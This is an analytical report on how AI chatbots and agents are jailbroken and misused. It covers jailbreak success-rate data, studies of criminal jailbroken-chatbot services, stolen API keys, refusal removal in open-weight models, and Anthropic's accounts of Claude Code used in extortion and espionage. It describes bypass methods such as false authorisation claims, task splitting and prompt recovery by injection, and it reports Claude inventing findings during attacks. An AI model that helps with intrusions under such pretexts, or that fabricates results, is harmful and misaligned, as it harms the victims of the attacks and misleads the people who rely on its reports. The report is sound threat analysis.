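| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
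| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Publishing only the first column would have given a misleading impression of most of these models. GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 against single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversation. All three Amazon models in the study resisted attacks better in conversation than against single prompts, so persistence does not always help the attacker. Part of the difference may arise because Cisco organised the two sets of attacks differently.

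Small differences in the table mean little. For a success rate p measured on n attacks, Conley and Chang use the standard margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.112 and n at 466, the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 in conversation is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 for Nova 2 Lite. The two differ by 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because the formula treats every attack as independent and several took place in the same conversation. The gap between 8 and 88 percent is still too large to be due to chance.

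How Cisco judged success is less clear than how the rates were calculated. An attack counted as successful if Cisco's evaluation process classified the attacker's objective as achieved. Conley and Chang did not recheck these classifications, and they warn readers not to treat the rates as a measure of actual harm. Cisco's team had also built the test partly from prompts that tended to succeed, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary attackers succeed.

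Across all 15 models, attacks in conversation succeeded 61 percent of the time on murder, 51 percent on the exploitation of forests, 48 percent on branded content and 4 percent on bomb threats. Each figure comes from only 54 to 75 attacks. An attacker gains very little when a model breaks a rule about branded content, even though this counts as a failure in the test.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on Cisco's research into chatbots and biological weapons. According to Constantin, the researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to bypass their restrictions and give information about such weapons within five turns of conversation. The article's headline combines this with a success rate of 88 percent. That figure matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, across all subjects in the test. It is not the success rate for five-turn conversations about biological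 weapons, and it doesn't apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Why the results differ

Kuszmar and Mindgard got past safeguards with very little new effort, while hundreds of people failed to find a universal way past Anthropic's classifiers. Much of the difference comes from the subject of the requests. Companies work hardest to prevent the harms they fear most, and a fix for one subject may not protect another. Anthropic's successor system could therefore work as reported while Inception continued to produce forbidden answers on other subjects.

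Cisco's result for Claude on biological weapons is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because both concern the same subject. But the two companies used different standards. Anthropic was looking for universal jailbreaks, and Cisco may have found only narrow ones. Anthropic might also have allowed some of the answers Cisco obtained, since information about biological weapons ranges from textbook history to laboratory instructions.

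Whether a prompt works depends on the product as well as the model. Conley and Chang tested models through the API, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished chatbot may have, so their success rates could be too high for a well-protected product. But Mindgard attacked ChatGPT as customers use it, with OpenAI's checks in place, and still succeeded. A single setting can also change the result. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversation from 88 to 43 percent, and a customer of a business that uses Grok would not normally know which setting the business had chosen.

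Some products had so little protection that it is hard to say a fix failed. Malwarebytes describes a test in which reporters got sexualised images from Grok with 45 of 55 prompts. Five days later, 29 of 43 prompts still worked, even after the reporters told Grok that the people shown had not consented. The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, a drop that someone who wanted such an image would barely have noticed.

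The result also depends on the attacker's effort. Kuszmar reused his old prompts word for word, which requires no skill. Mindgard changed its prompt after OpenAI's February fix, so it needed some understanding of why the first version had worked. The UK institute's experts started without a working prompt and spent hours looking for one. A fix can stop people who copy old prompts and slow down those who adapt them, but make almost no difference to experts who are prepared to start again.

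A company could tell the public much more than "resolved" without helping attackers. It could name the models and products it fixed, give the date, and report how many times it tested the original prompt and how many reworded versions it tried. It could also promise to repeat the test on each new model. Users could then tell whether the company had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one wording of the prompt, and a researcher like Kuszmar would know which claim to check.

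## The sale of jailbroken chatbots to criminals

People who can only copy existing jailbreak prompts are stuck when a company blocks them, but they can pay a seller to keep finding new ones. The seller gets access to a language model, often one run by a large AI company, and puts a simple chat page in front of it. When a customer types a request, the seller's software adds a jailbreak and sends both to the model. The customer sees only the answer and doesn't need to know that a jailbreak was used.

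Hiding the prompt protects the seller's income, because customers who could read it could use it themselves and stop paying. If the model's developer blocks the prompt, the seller can switch to another without telling anyone. But the developer may find it suspicious when requests from many customers come through one account.

### The market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. The researchers used 145 search terms to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, dating from ChatGPT's release to October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious AI service, covering 14 services from 11 sellers. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from 2 to 12 during July and August.

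The paper's headline figure of 212 includes 198 chatbots from two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots. These were public projects rather than products on a criminal market. The test for including them was also lenient. A chatbot qualified if a classifier flagged its description as unsuitable for work and it gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three attempts. Shen and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 answered about 9 percent of malware questions without any jailbreak, so an unmodified chatbot might have met the second condition.

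On one of the websites, the flagged chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. These figures show considerable interest but don't measure how many users wanted help with a crime.

### What lay behind the services

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, buying seven and getting free trial copies of two. They read the source code when they had it and otherwise monitored network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers. They then gave each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. The table shows how often the code compiled (meaning a computer could process it as a program), the phishing emails were readable, and the phishing pages worked in a browser.

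| What the seller supplied | Price | Code compiled | Emails readable | Pages worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt, model not identified | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| Jailbreak prompt, model not identified | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, no jailbreak identified | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
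| Older OpenAI model | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| Older OpenAI model | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| Older OpenAI model | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Open-weight model | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 0% |

Only four of the nine services clearly depended on a jailbreak. Three others used older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as "uncensored", so the sellers had little to override. Code from those three compiled 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 28 percent for the four that used jailbreaks. Nine services are too few for a firm comparison, however, and the best result for code came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. Price was a poor guide to quality, as the $120 service did badly on all three tasks while the $10 one did well on two.

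The jailbreaks were not especially exclusive. The hidden prompt behind the $64.98 service resembled one posted publicly on Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's free website. Hiding a prompt didn't protect it well either. Of the 198 public chatbots, 55 concealed their instructions, and the researchers recovered the instructions of 54 through prompt injection. A knowledgeable customer might have done the same to a paid service, but would have had less reason to buy one.

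When OpenAI retired its older models on 4 January 2024, the three services that used them stopped working. Two more disappeared when their websites shut down, which left four of the nine services running by March. Retiring a model stops misuse much more completely than blocking a prompt, but it also takes the model away from every legitimate customer.

### Prices, revenue and fraud

Most sellers charged a subscription, and the most expensive service cost $199 a month. Lin and colleagues compare this with $399 for a conventional computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and conclude that the AI services were cheaper. The comparison makes the services look like a better deal than they were, because the worm was a finished program and the services often produced code that didn't compile.

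The researchers traced payments to one well-known service through its Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the service received $28,325 in 84 payments, with nearly all of the money in Bitcoin. The advertised price was €109 a month, but the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 Ethereum payments about $27, so the total doesn't give a reliable number of subscribers.

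The service's earnings also don't prove that it worked. Lin and colleagues paid for it and never received access. Two other sellers also took their money and sent nothing, and a fourth refused to sell because the researchers' questions made him suspicious. Customers on underground forums had complained of fraud by four services, including the one that earned $28,325. That service later announced that it was closing because of media pressure, but its storefront was still online in June 2024.

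People who buy jailbroken chatbots for crime can't inspect them openly before paying, and can't easily go to the police if the seller cheats them. Some sellers may have found it more profitable to advertise a jailbroken chatbot than to run one. News about criminal AI often cites counts of advertisements, which include such sellers along with those who delivered something.

### How useful the output was

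To check whether the code was harmful, two security professionals reviewed 30 samples that had compiled and passed VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They judged 26 malicious. The samples included programs to delete files and steal browser cookies, so a buyer with little skill could get basic malware that ordinary scanners missed.

The services did much worse when the task was specific. Lin and colleagues asked them to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for two known flaws in call-centre software. The services produced 50, of which 22 compiled. None of the 22 worked when the researchers ran them against a copy of the software, and eight just printed a description of the flaw. The researchers then tried 39 exploits, including some written for a third flaw, on a training program full of deliberate weaknesses, and seven succeeded.

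The phishing material was less convincing than what criminals already had. In a survey, 83 people judged a mix of genuine and fraudulent emails and web pages. They recognised 78 percent of the phishing emails from these services, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. For web pages, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The survey tested only the content, because it hid the sender and web addresses that people often use to spot a fraud.

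The researchers also looked for the services' output in real attacks. They found no match among 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and VirusTotal had no earlier record of the malware samples from the services. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services in attacks, because a model's output varies each time and criminals would have made different requests. Still, the study gives little reason to think that these services made competent criminals much more dangerous in 2023. They probably mainly helped people who couldn't write malware at all, and those people would also have had trouble fixing it when it failed.

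These results are dated because the models behind the services were far weaker than those of 2026. A similar service built on a current model could be much more useful to its buyers.

### The arithmetic of reuse

A seller can afford to spend far longer on a jailbreak than any single customer would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt takes 40 hours to find and that customers use it 10,000 times before the developer blocks it. The work per use is:

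40 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 uses = 14.4 seconds

The result depends heavily on how soon the developer blocks the prompt.

| Uses before the prompt stops working | Work per use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 100 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 4 hours |

A developer can raise this cost by making prompts harder to find or by blocking them sooner. In this simple model, making a prompt take ten times as much searching to find raises the cost as much as blocking it after a tenth as many uses. Detection is therefore as valuable as resistance, but companies that advertise their safeguards usually report only how long the safeguards resisted attack.

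Reusing a jailbreak prompt spreads out the work of finding it, even when the safeguards are strong. If a seller needed 3,700 hours, the total time spent in Anthropic's public classifier test, to find a single prompt, 10,000 uses would reduce the work to about 22 minutes per use. However, those classifiers cover subjects such as chemical weapons, for which a seller would struggle to find 10,000 customers, and such requests would attract far more attention than requests for phishing emails.

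Someone who posts a jailbreak prompt for free also saves others the work of finding one, but earns nothing from it. Selling the prompt gives its finder a reason to look for a replacement when it stops working. But a seller also has to pay the developer for every answer the model produces, unless the bill goes to someone else.

### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Businesses that build products on a company's model identify themselves with an API key, which works like a password. A thief who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

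Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which it accuses of building a business on such keys. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' credentials left exposed in public places and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Information Security Buzz reports that members then changed what the services could do and resold access.

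The network's "creators" developed the tools, its "providers" distributed them, and its "users" generated the forbidden content. The users therefore didn't need to steal a key or know how to get around a filter. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*, lists the alleged content as misogynistic images, intimate images of celebrities made without their consent, and other sexually explicit material. The group made this content with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

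Microsoft filed the lawsuit in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. On 27 February 2025 it submitted an amended complaint that named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft (2025) accuses the defendants of racketeering under federal law and, under Virginia law, of trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property) and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting someone else's business dealings). It asks for damages and for court orders to stop the activity.

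Microsoft alleges that the defendants used stolen credentials and custom software to break into its computers, then used those computers for harmful or unlawful purposes. A court can rule on these allegations without deciding whether jailbreaking itself is illegal. A person who typed a jailbreak into their own paid account would be harder to sue on these grounds, because they would have violated the company's terms but not broken into its computers.

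Using a stolen key moved the cost and much of the suspicion onto the victim, but the group evidently still had to get around restrictions on what the image generator would make. Cancelling the key would have ended the use of that account, but the method for getting around the restrictions would still have worked. If only the filter had been repaired, the thieves would have kept free access for other purposes.

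Identifying four people is more than an account ban can achieve. But a civil judgment can't send anyone to prison, and an American company would probably find it much harder to collect damages in Iran than in Britain.

### What sellers offered by 2026

Later evidence comes mainly from companies that investigate abuse of their own products. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports persistent demand for criminal AI tools on English- and Russian-language forums. The group, which tracks hackers, found that criminals still struggled to develop their own models and relied on commercial ones.

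One toolkit combined several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, with freely available software. Its seller advertised it as a private, custom-built AI that ran on the seller's own machines and could write malware and phishing messages. Customers who believed this were sending their requests to the kind of company they were trying to avoid, where staff could examine them. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the toolkit.

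The February issue also describes a black market in API keys. Attackers steal many of these keys from poorly secured open-source programs for connecting to AI services. Organisations with large cloud accounts are attractive targets. Intruders sometimes use a stolen key themselves during an attack, as the next section describes.

In May, another issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a more organised trade in access. Some tools register accounts automatically and exploit free trials. Others combine many accounts behind one connection, so several people can share them and split the cost. People can use such tools to resell access without permission. The tools also weaken account monitoring, because they may scatter one user's requests among dozens of accounts and mix them with those of strangers. Google suggests looking for signs of the shared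 connections.

By 2026, a seller could offer cheap, anonymous use of a leading model, with or without a jailbreak. Anonymity matters even to someone who has a working prompt, since a ban is a minor setback when another account is ready. Anonymity alone may be enough for a criminal whose requests look innocent, such as translating a polite business email.

Neither issue estimates how many people sell or buy these services. Google can see abuse of Gemini much better than abuse of its competitors' models, and it has little view of sellers who run open-weight models privately. Its finding that criminals depend on commercial models may partly reflect this limited visibility.

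### Open-weight models as a substitute

A seller who runs an open-weight model has no account to lose and pays the developer nothing. In 2023, only one of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained ran on such a model, and the code it generated compiled only 21 percent of the time. Better open-weight models have since made this approach a more serious alternative. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February.

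The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits by itself. Vonk (2026) reports the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. In 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 had a success rate of 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of those tasks.

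GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests, but simple ways around its safeguards worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues. They did not work on Claude with its safeguards on. But Vonk points out that two of the three methods need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. That part of the result shows the advantage of keeping a model on its developer's own computers, and doesn't show that Claude's refusal training is better.

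Anyone who has a model's files can also alter the model so that it rarely refuses, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 in computing costs and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused 2 to 12 percent, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. Other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

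The developer can't stop people using an altered model, so a seller can spread the $1,200 over every use until the model is no longer worth having. Running the model costs more. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which most individual criminals would have to rent, so a seller can charge for running the model even when the model itself is free. A single job can still cost little. A smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. At Zhipu's prices, that would have cost $20.40.

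Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since it competes with Zhipu and doesn't release its own models' files. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, gave a more modest assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far but placed it about four months behind the best American models. On one set of exploit tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4 percent, against 44.4 percent for the leading American model. CAISI gave each model three attempts at a task and awarded partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

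If CAISI's estimate is right, a jailbroken leading model puts a criminal roughly four months ahead of one using an altered open-weight model. That lead probably matters very little for phishing emails or simple malware. It matters more for finding new flaws in well-defended software, where the leading models were still well ahead.

Tests of a model's capability don't establish that criminals have used it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's files became available, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, discovered and traced to the tools behind it, and tracing is harder here because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Zhipu.

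## Misused chatbots in hacking campaigns, 2025–2026

People who bought a jailbroken chatbot in 2023 got a phishing email or a piece of code and had to carry out the rest of the crime themselves. By 2025, AI agents could do much of that work. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command without waiting for a person. Claude Code, an agent Anthropic built for writing and repairing software, works this way on the user's own computer. The same abilities are useful for breaking into a network.

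Anthropic has published accounts of several campaigns in which hackers used Claude. In the two 2025 campaigns described here, the attackers got Claude's help by presenting their break-ins as authorised security testing. The espionage group also split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking them as ordinary ransomware does. The demands started at $75,000 in Bitcoin and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic gives no figure for any ransom payments.

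Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped during the break-ins, wrote malware and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's figures. A thief could spend days searching a large organisation's files for the few pages worth threatening to publish, so Claude's help with the stolen files may have mattered as much as the hacking.

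Anthropic did not estimate what share of the work Claude did. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But in November, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in the same campaign. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude took part in every stage while the criminal directed it. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, so they were probably not a beginner.

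Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with other organisations, but by then the criminal already had the data.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

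The group had written software that gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code at once and collected the results. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of this tactical work by itself. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. They made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter web summary of the same title (2025).

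The full report includes two examples of how long each side worked.

| Stage | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

An operator who spends 10 minutes on each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once. In practice the number would be lower, because the operators had to check Claude's output. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

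The 80 to 90 percent figure is also rougher than it looks. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which measure activity rather than importance, so a person who picks a government agency as a target and approves the theft of its files would be counted as doing almost none of the work.

The persistence of the attack eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

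### The campaigns reported in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, European governments and companies that make parts for military drones.

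CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit more than 20" organisations, but Anthropic's own count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or early scouting. The confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organisations, the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

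The group used AI at every stage, including to keep its malware hidden. AI agents tested the malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it no longer was. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise a hacking tool, because the attacker then had to build another. Anthropic suggests that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", replace tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

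Anthropic gives no percentage for Claude's share of this campaign. A person made each targeting decision and otherwise mostly adjusted the instructions that drove the automated work. Some jobs, such as collecting files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule without human involvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case it described and shared intelligence with authorities and industry where appropriate.

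Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let the holder into an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

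In several break-ins, the affiliates also found the victim's API keys for AI services. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks, during which the group broke into a French retail chain, probed another company's systems, continued its attack on a non-profit and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the affiliates and worked with victims and the authorities. But banning an attacker's own account does not disable a stolen key, which works until someone notices and cancels it.

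A French-speaking activist described in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Working alone, the activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and news outlets, and got into at least 14. SecurityBrief reports that Google saw a similar case, in which an intruder in a victim's cloud account switched on the AI services there and tried to get more computing power for them.

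### What 832 banned accounts were doing

These campaigns are among the most serious that Anthropic has found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. All had enough detail to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The sample therefore excludes anyone Anthropic did not catch and banned users whose activity was poorly documented.

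| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare tools, as buyers of jailbroken chatbots had in 2023. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement (the last row of the table). Their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 for the whole group.

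The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise. They also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they can't establish that from a sample chosen for good documentation.

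Neither a user's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used was a good guide to risk. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other ratings. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users used just as many. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software that linked the techniques together and let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next.

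That software is also easier to get now. GTG-1002 had to build its own in 2025, but Anthropic reports that free public programs now reproduce much of it and that several of the attackers it caught in 2026 used them. These programs spread much as jailbreak prompts once did.

### Whether the attackers needed a jailbreak

Anthropic states in its web summary that the espionage group got Claude's help by "jailbreaking it". The term fits because the group got Claude to break into a government agency's network, a task that Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The group did this without strange encoding or optimised text.

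A false claim of authorisation is harder to classify as a jailbreak when the attacker uses no other trick. Companies hire security testers to attack their own networks, and Anthropic wants Claude to be useful to those testers. Claude cannot check whether a contract exists, so when it helps an impostor, its training may have worked as intended on false information. Google reported the same problem in November 2025, saying hackers had posed as students or researchers to get restricted information from Gemini. Training a model to distrust such claims would also make it refuse real testers, students and researchers.

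The extortionist used this kind of cover story, but it doesn't explain everything Claude did. A security test might well involve scanning a network and trying stolen passwords, but not demanding Bitcoin from a hospital. The cover story didn't fit the request for ransom notes, so Claude's refusal training must have failed as well.

Sometimes the attacker just asks for something that has legitimate uses. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, that tried to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the users asked for step-by-step coding help after the chatbot blocked their direct requests. ChatGPT did not supply the finished malware on request, but a programmer who knows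 how the parts fit together can ask for each one separately, and many of those parts also appear in ordinary software.

North Korean workers who fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies needed jailbreaks even less, because their requests contained nothing for a safeguard to block. Anthropic found that 61 percent of their activity on Claude was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26 percent was general programming.

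Anthropic does not identify a jailbreak in its accounts of GTG-20006 or the ShinyHunters affiliates. Some of their requests could have passed as normal work. One affiliate searched published apps on a huge scale for passwords that programmers had left in by mistake, and security researchers also look for these. Repeatedly rewriting malware until security products miss it is much harder to pass off as normal work, so GTG-20006 probably either disguised its purpose or got past a safeguard.

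Anthropic describes refusals elsewhere in the same report. For example, when Claude objected to parts of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. The report doesn't mention refusals in the cases of GTG-20006 and the affiliates, which may mean that Claude rarely refused them. This is weak evidence, though, because a company also has good reason not to publish what gets past its safeguards.

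Each of these situations needs a different fix. Better training or a classifier can stop requests that the model should refuse from anyone. If a user is an impostor, the company has to check their identity outside the conversation. If each request is acceptable on its own, only someone who reviews the whole account can see the crime.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some requests outright, such as those for ransomware. The company sends riskier dual-use requests, which can help both attackers and defenders, through a programme that verifies defenders. Such a programme requires legitimate users to prove that they qualify, which may be harder for an independent researcher than for a large security company. A thief who steals a verified customer's key might also be able to use that customer's permission.

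### What sustained use gives an attacker

When a jailbroken service of 2023 produced faulty code, buyers could use it only if they knew how to repair it. An agent can fix the code itself by running it, reading the error message and trying again. This is probably the biggest practical difference between getting a forbidden answer from a chatbot and having an agent work on a task for hours.

An agent can also keep working while its user sleeps. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, whose automated search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month. The group saved its target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so the agents could resume where they had stopped.

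One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a similar case from Google's investigators, in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Security staff who check alerts the next morning would find out too late to stop attacks this fast.

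Handling many victims at once changes which victims are worth attacking. If an attack costs a certain amount and succeeds with a certain probability, the attacker breaks even when:

payoff from a successful attack = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt takes 50 hours of a hacker's time at $40 an hour and succeeds one time in ten. Each attempt costs $2,000, so a success has to bring in $20,000 to break even. If an agent reduces the hacker's time to 5 hours and uses $100 of computing, the cost falls to $300 and the break-even payoff to $3,000. With a stolen API key, the hacker pays nothing for computing, and the break-even payoff falls to $2,000. A small business that wasn't worth a week of a skilled hacker's time could then become a target, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed.

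The evidence that AI supplies missing skills is more mixed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that people with few technical skills had developed ransomware with AI, and that the North Korean workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it. But the people behind the larger campaigns were not novices. The two Chinese undergraduates were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. These cases show fairly capable people using AI to do the work of a team, but they don't show that anyone can now run such a campaign.

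### How OpenAI's and Google's accounts compare

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) is much less dramatic than Anthropic's reports. OpenAI found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that attackers became more productive at the end of 2025 in scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

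The disagreement is smaller than it appears, since Anthropic itself wrote in September 2026 that the attacks were familiar ones, such as phishing and the use of stolen passwords, but that their cost had changed. Some details were new, however. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. OpenAI's statement was also nearly a year old when Anthropic wrote this, and agents had improved a great deal since.

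The companies also see different parts of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several models at different points in one operation. A company that sees only a request to translate an email may reasonably classify the case as minor, even though the attacker is using another company's model to break into the network.

In November 2026 Google described an attack that went further than Anthropic's cases. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers' system monitored security updates, worked out which flaws the updates fixed, and attacked computers that still had those flaws. Google's analysts believe it was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. Judging by stolen data on one of the hackers' servers, the targets were French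 media, entertainment and education websites.

"No human involved" describes the system only once it was running, since somebody had built it and supplied its API keys. It combined leading models with others that ran on local machines. A developer could cancel the keys for its own model, but nobody could cut off the local ones, and the hackers may not have needed a jailbreak for those. Otto also reports that the tools favored speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces, which should help investigators, though perhaps too late for the victims.

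### How far to trust the reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Reporting that hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully, would embarrass Anthropic, but it could also attract customers by showing how powerful Claude is. Anthropic ended its espionage report by recommending AI for defence, which it sells. The original web summary also greatly overstated Claude's speed, giving it as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

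Anthropic's correction and its admission that Claude invented results suggest that the company was not just advertising. Google's reports provide a partial check. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for victims, so it can examine what happened on victims' computers as well as what someone typed into Gemini. But Google also sells AI, and no outside body has had access to all the companies' records.

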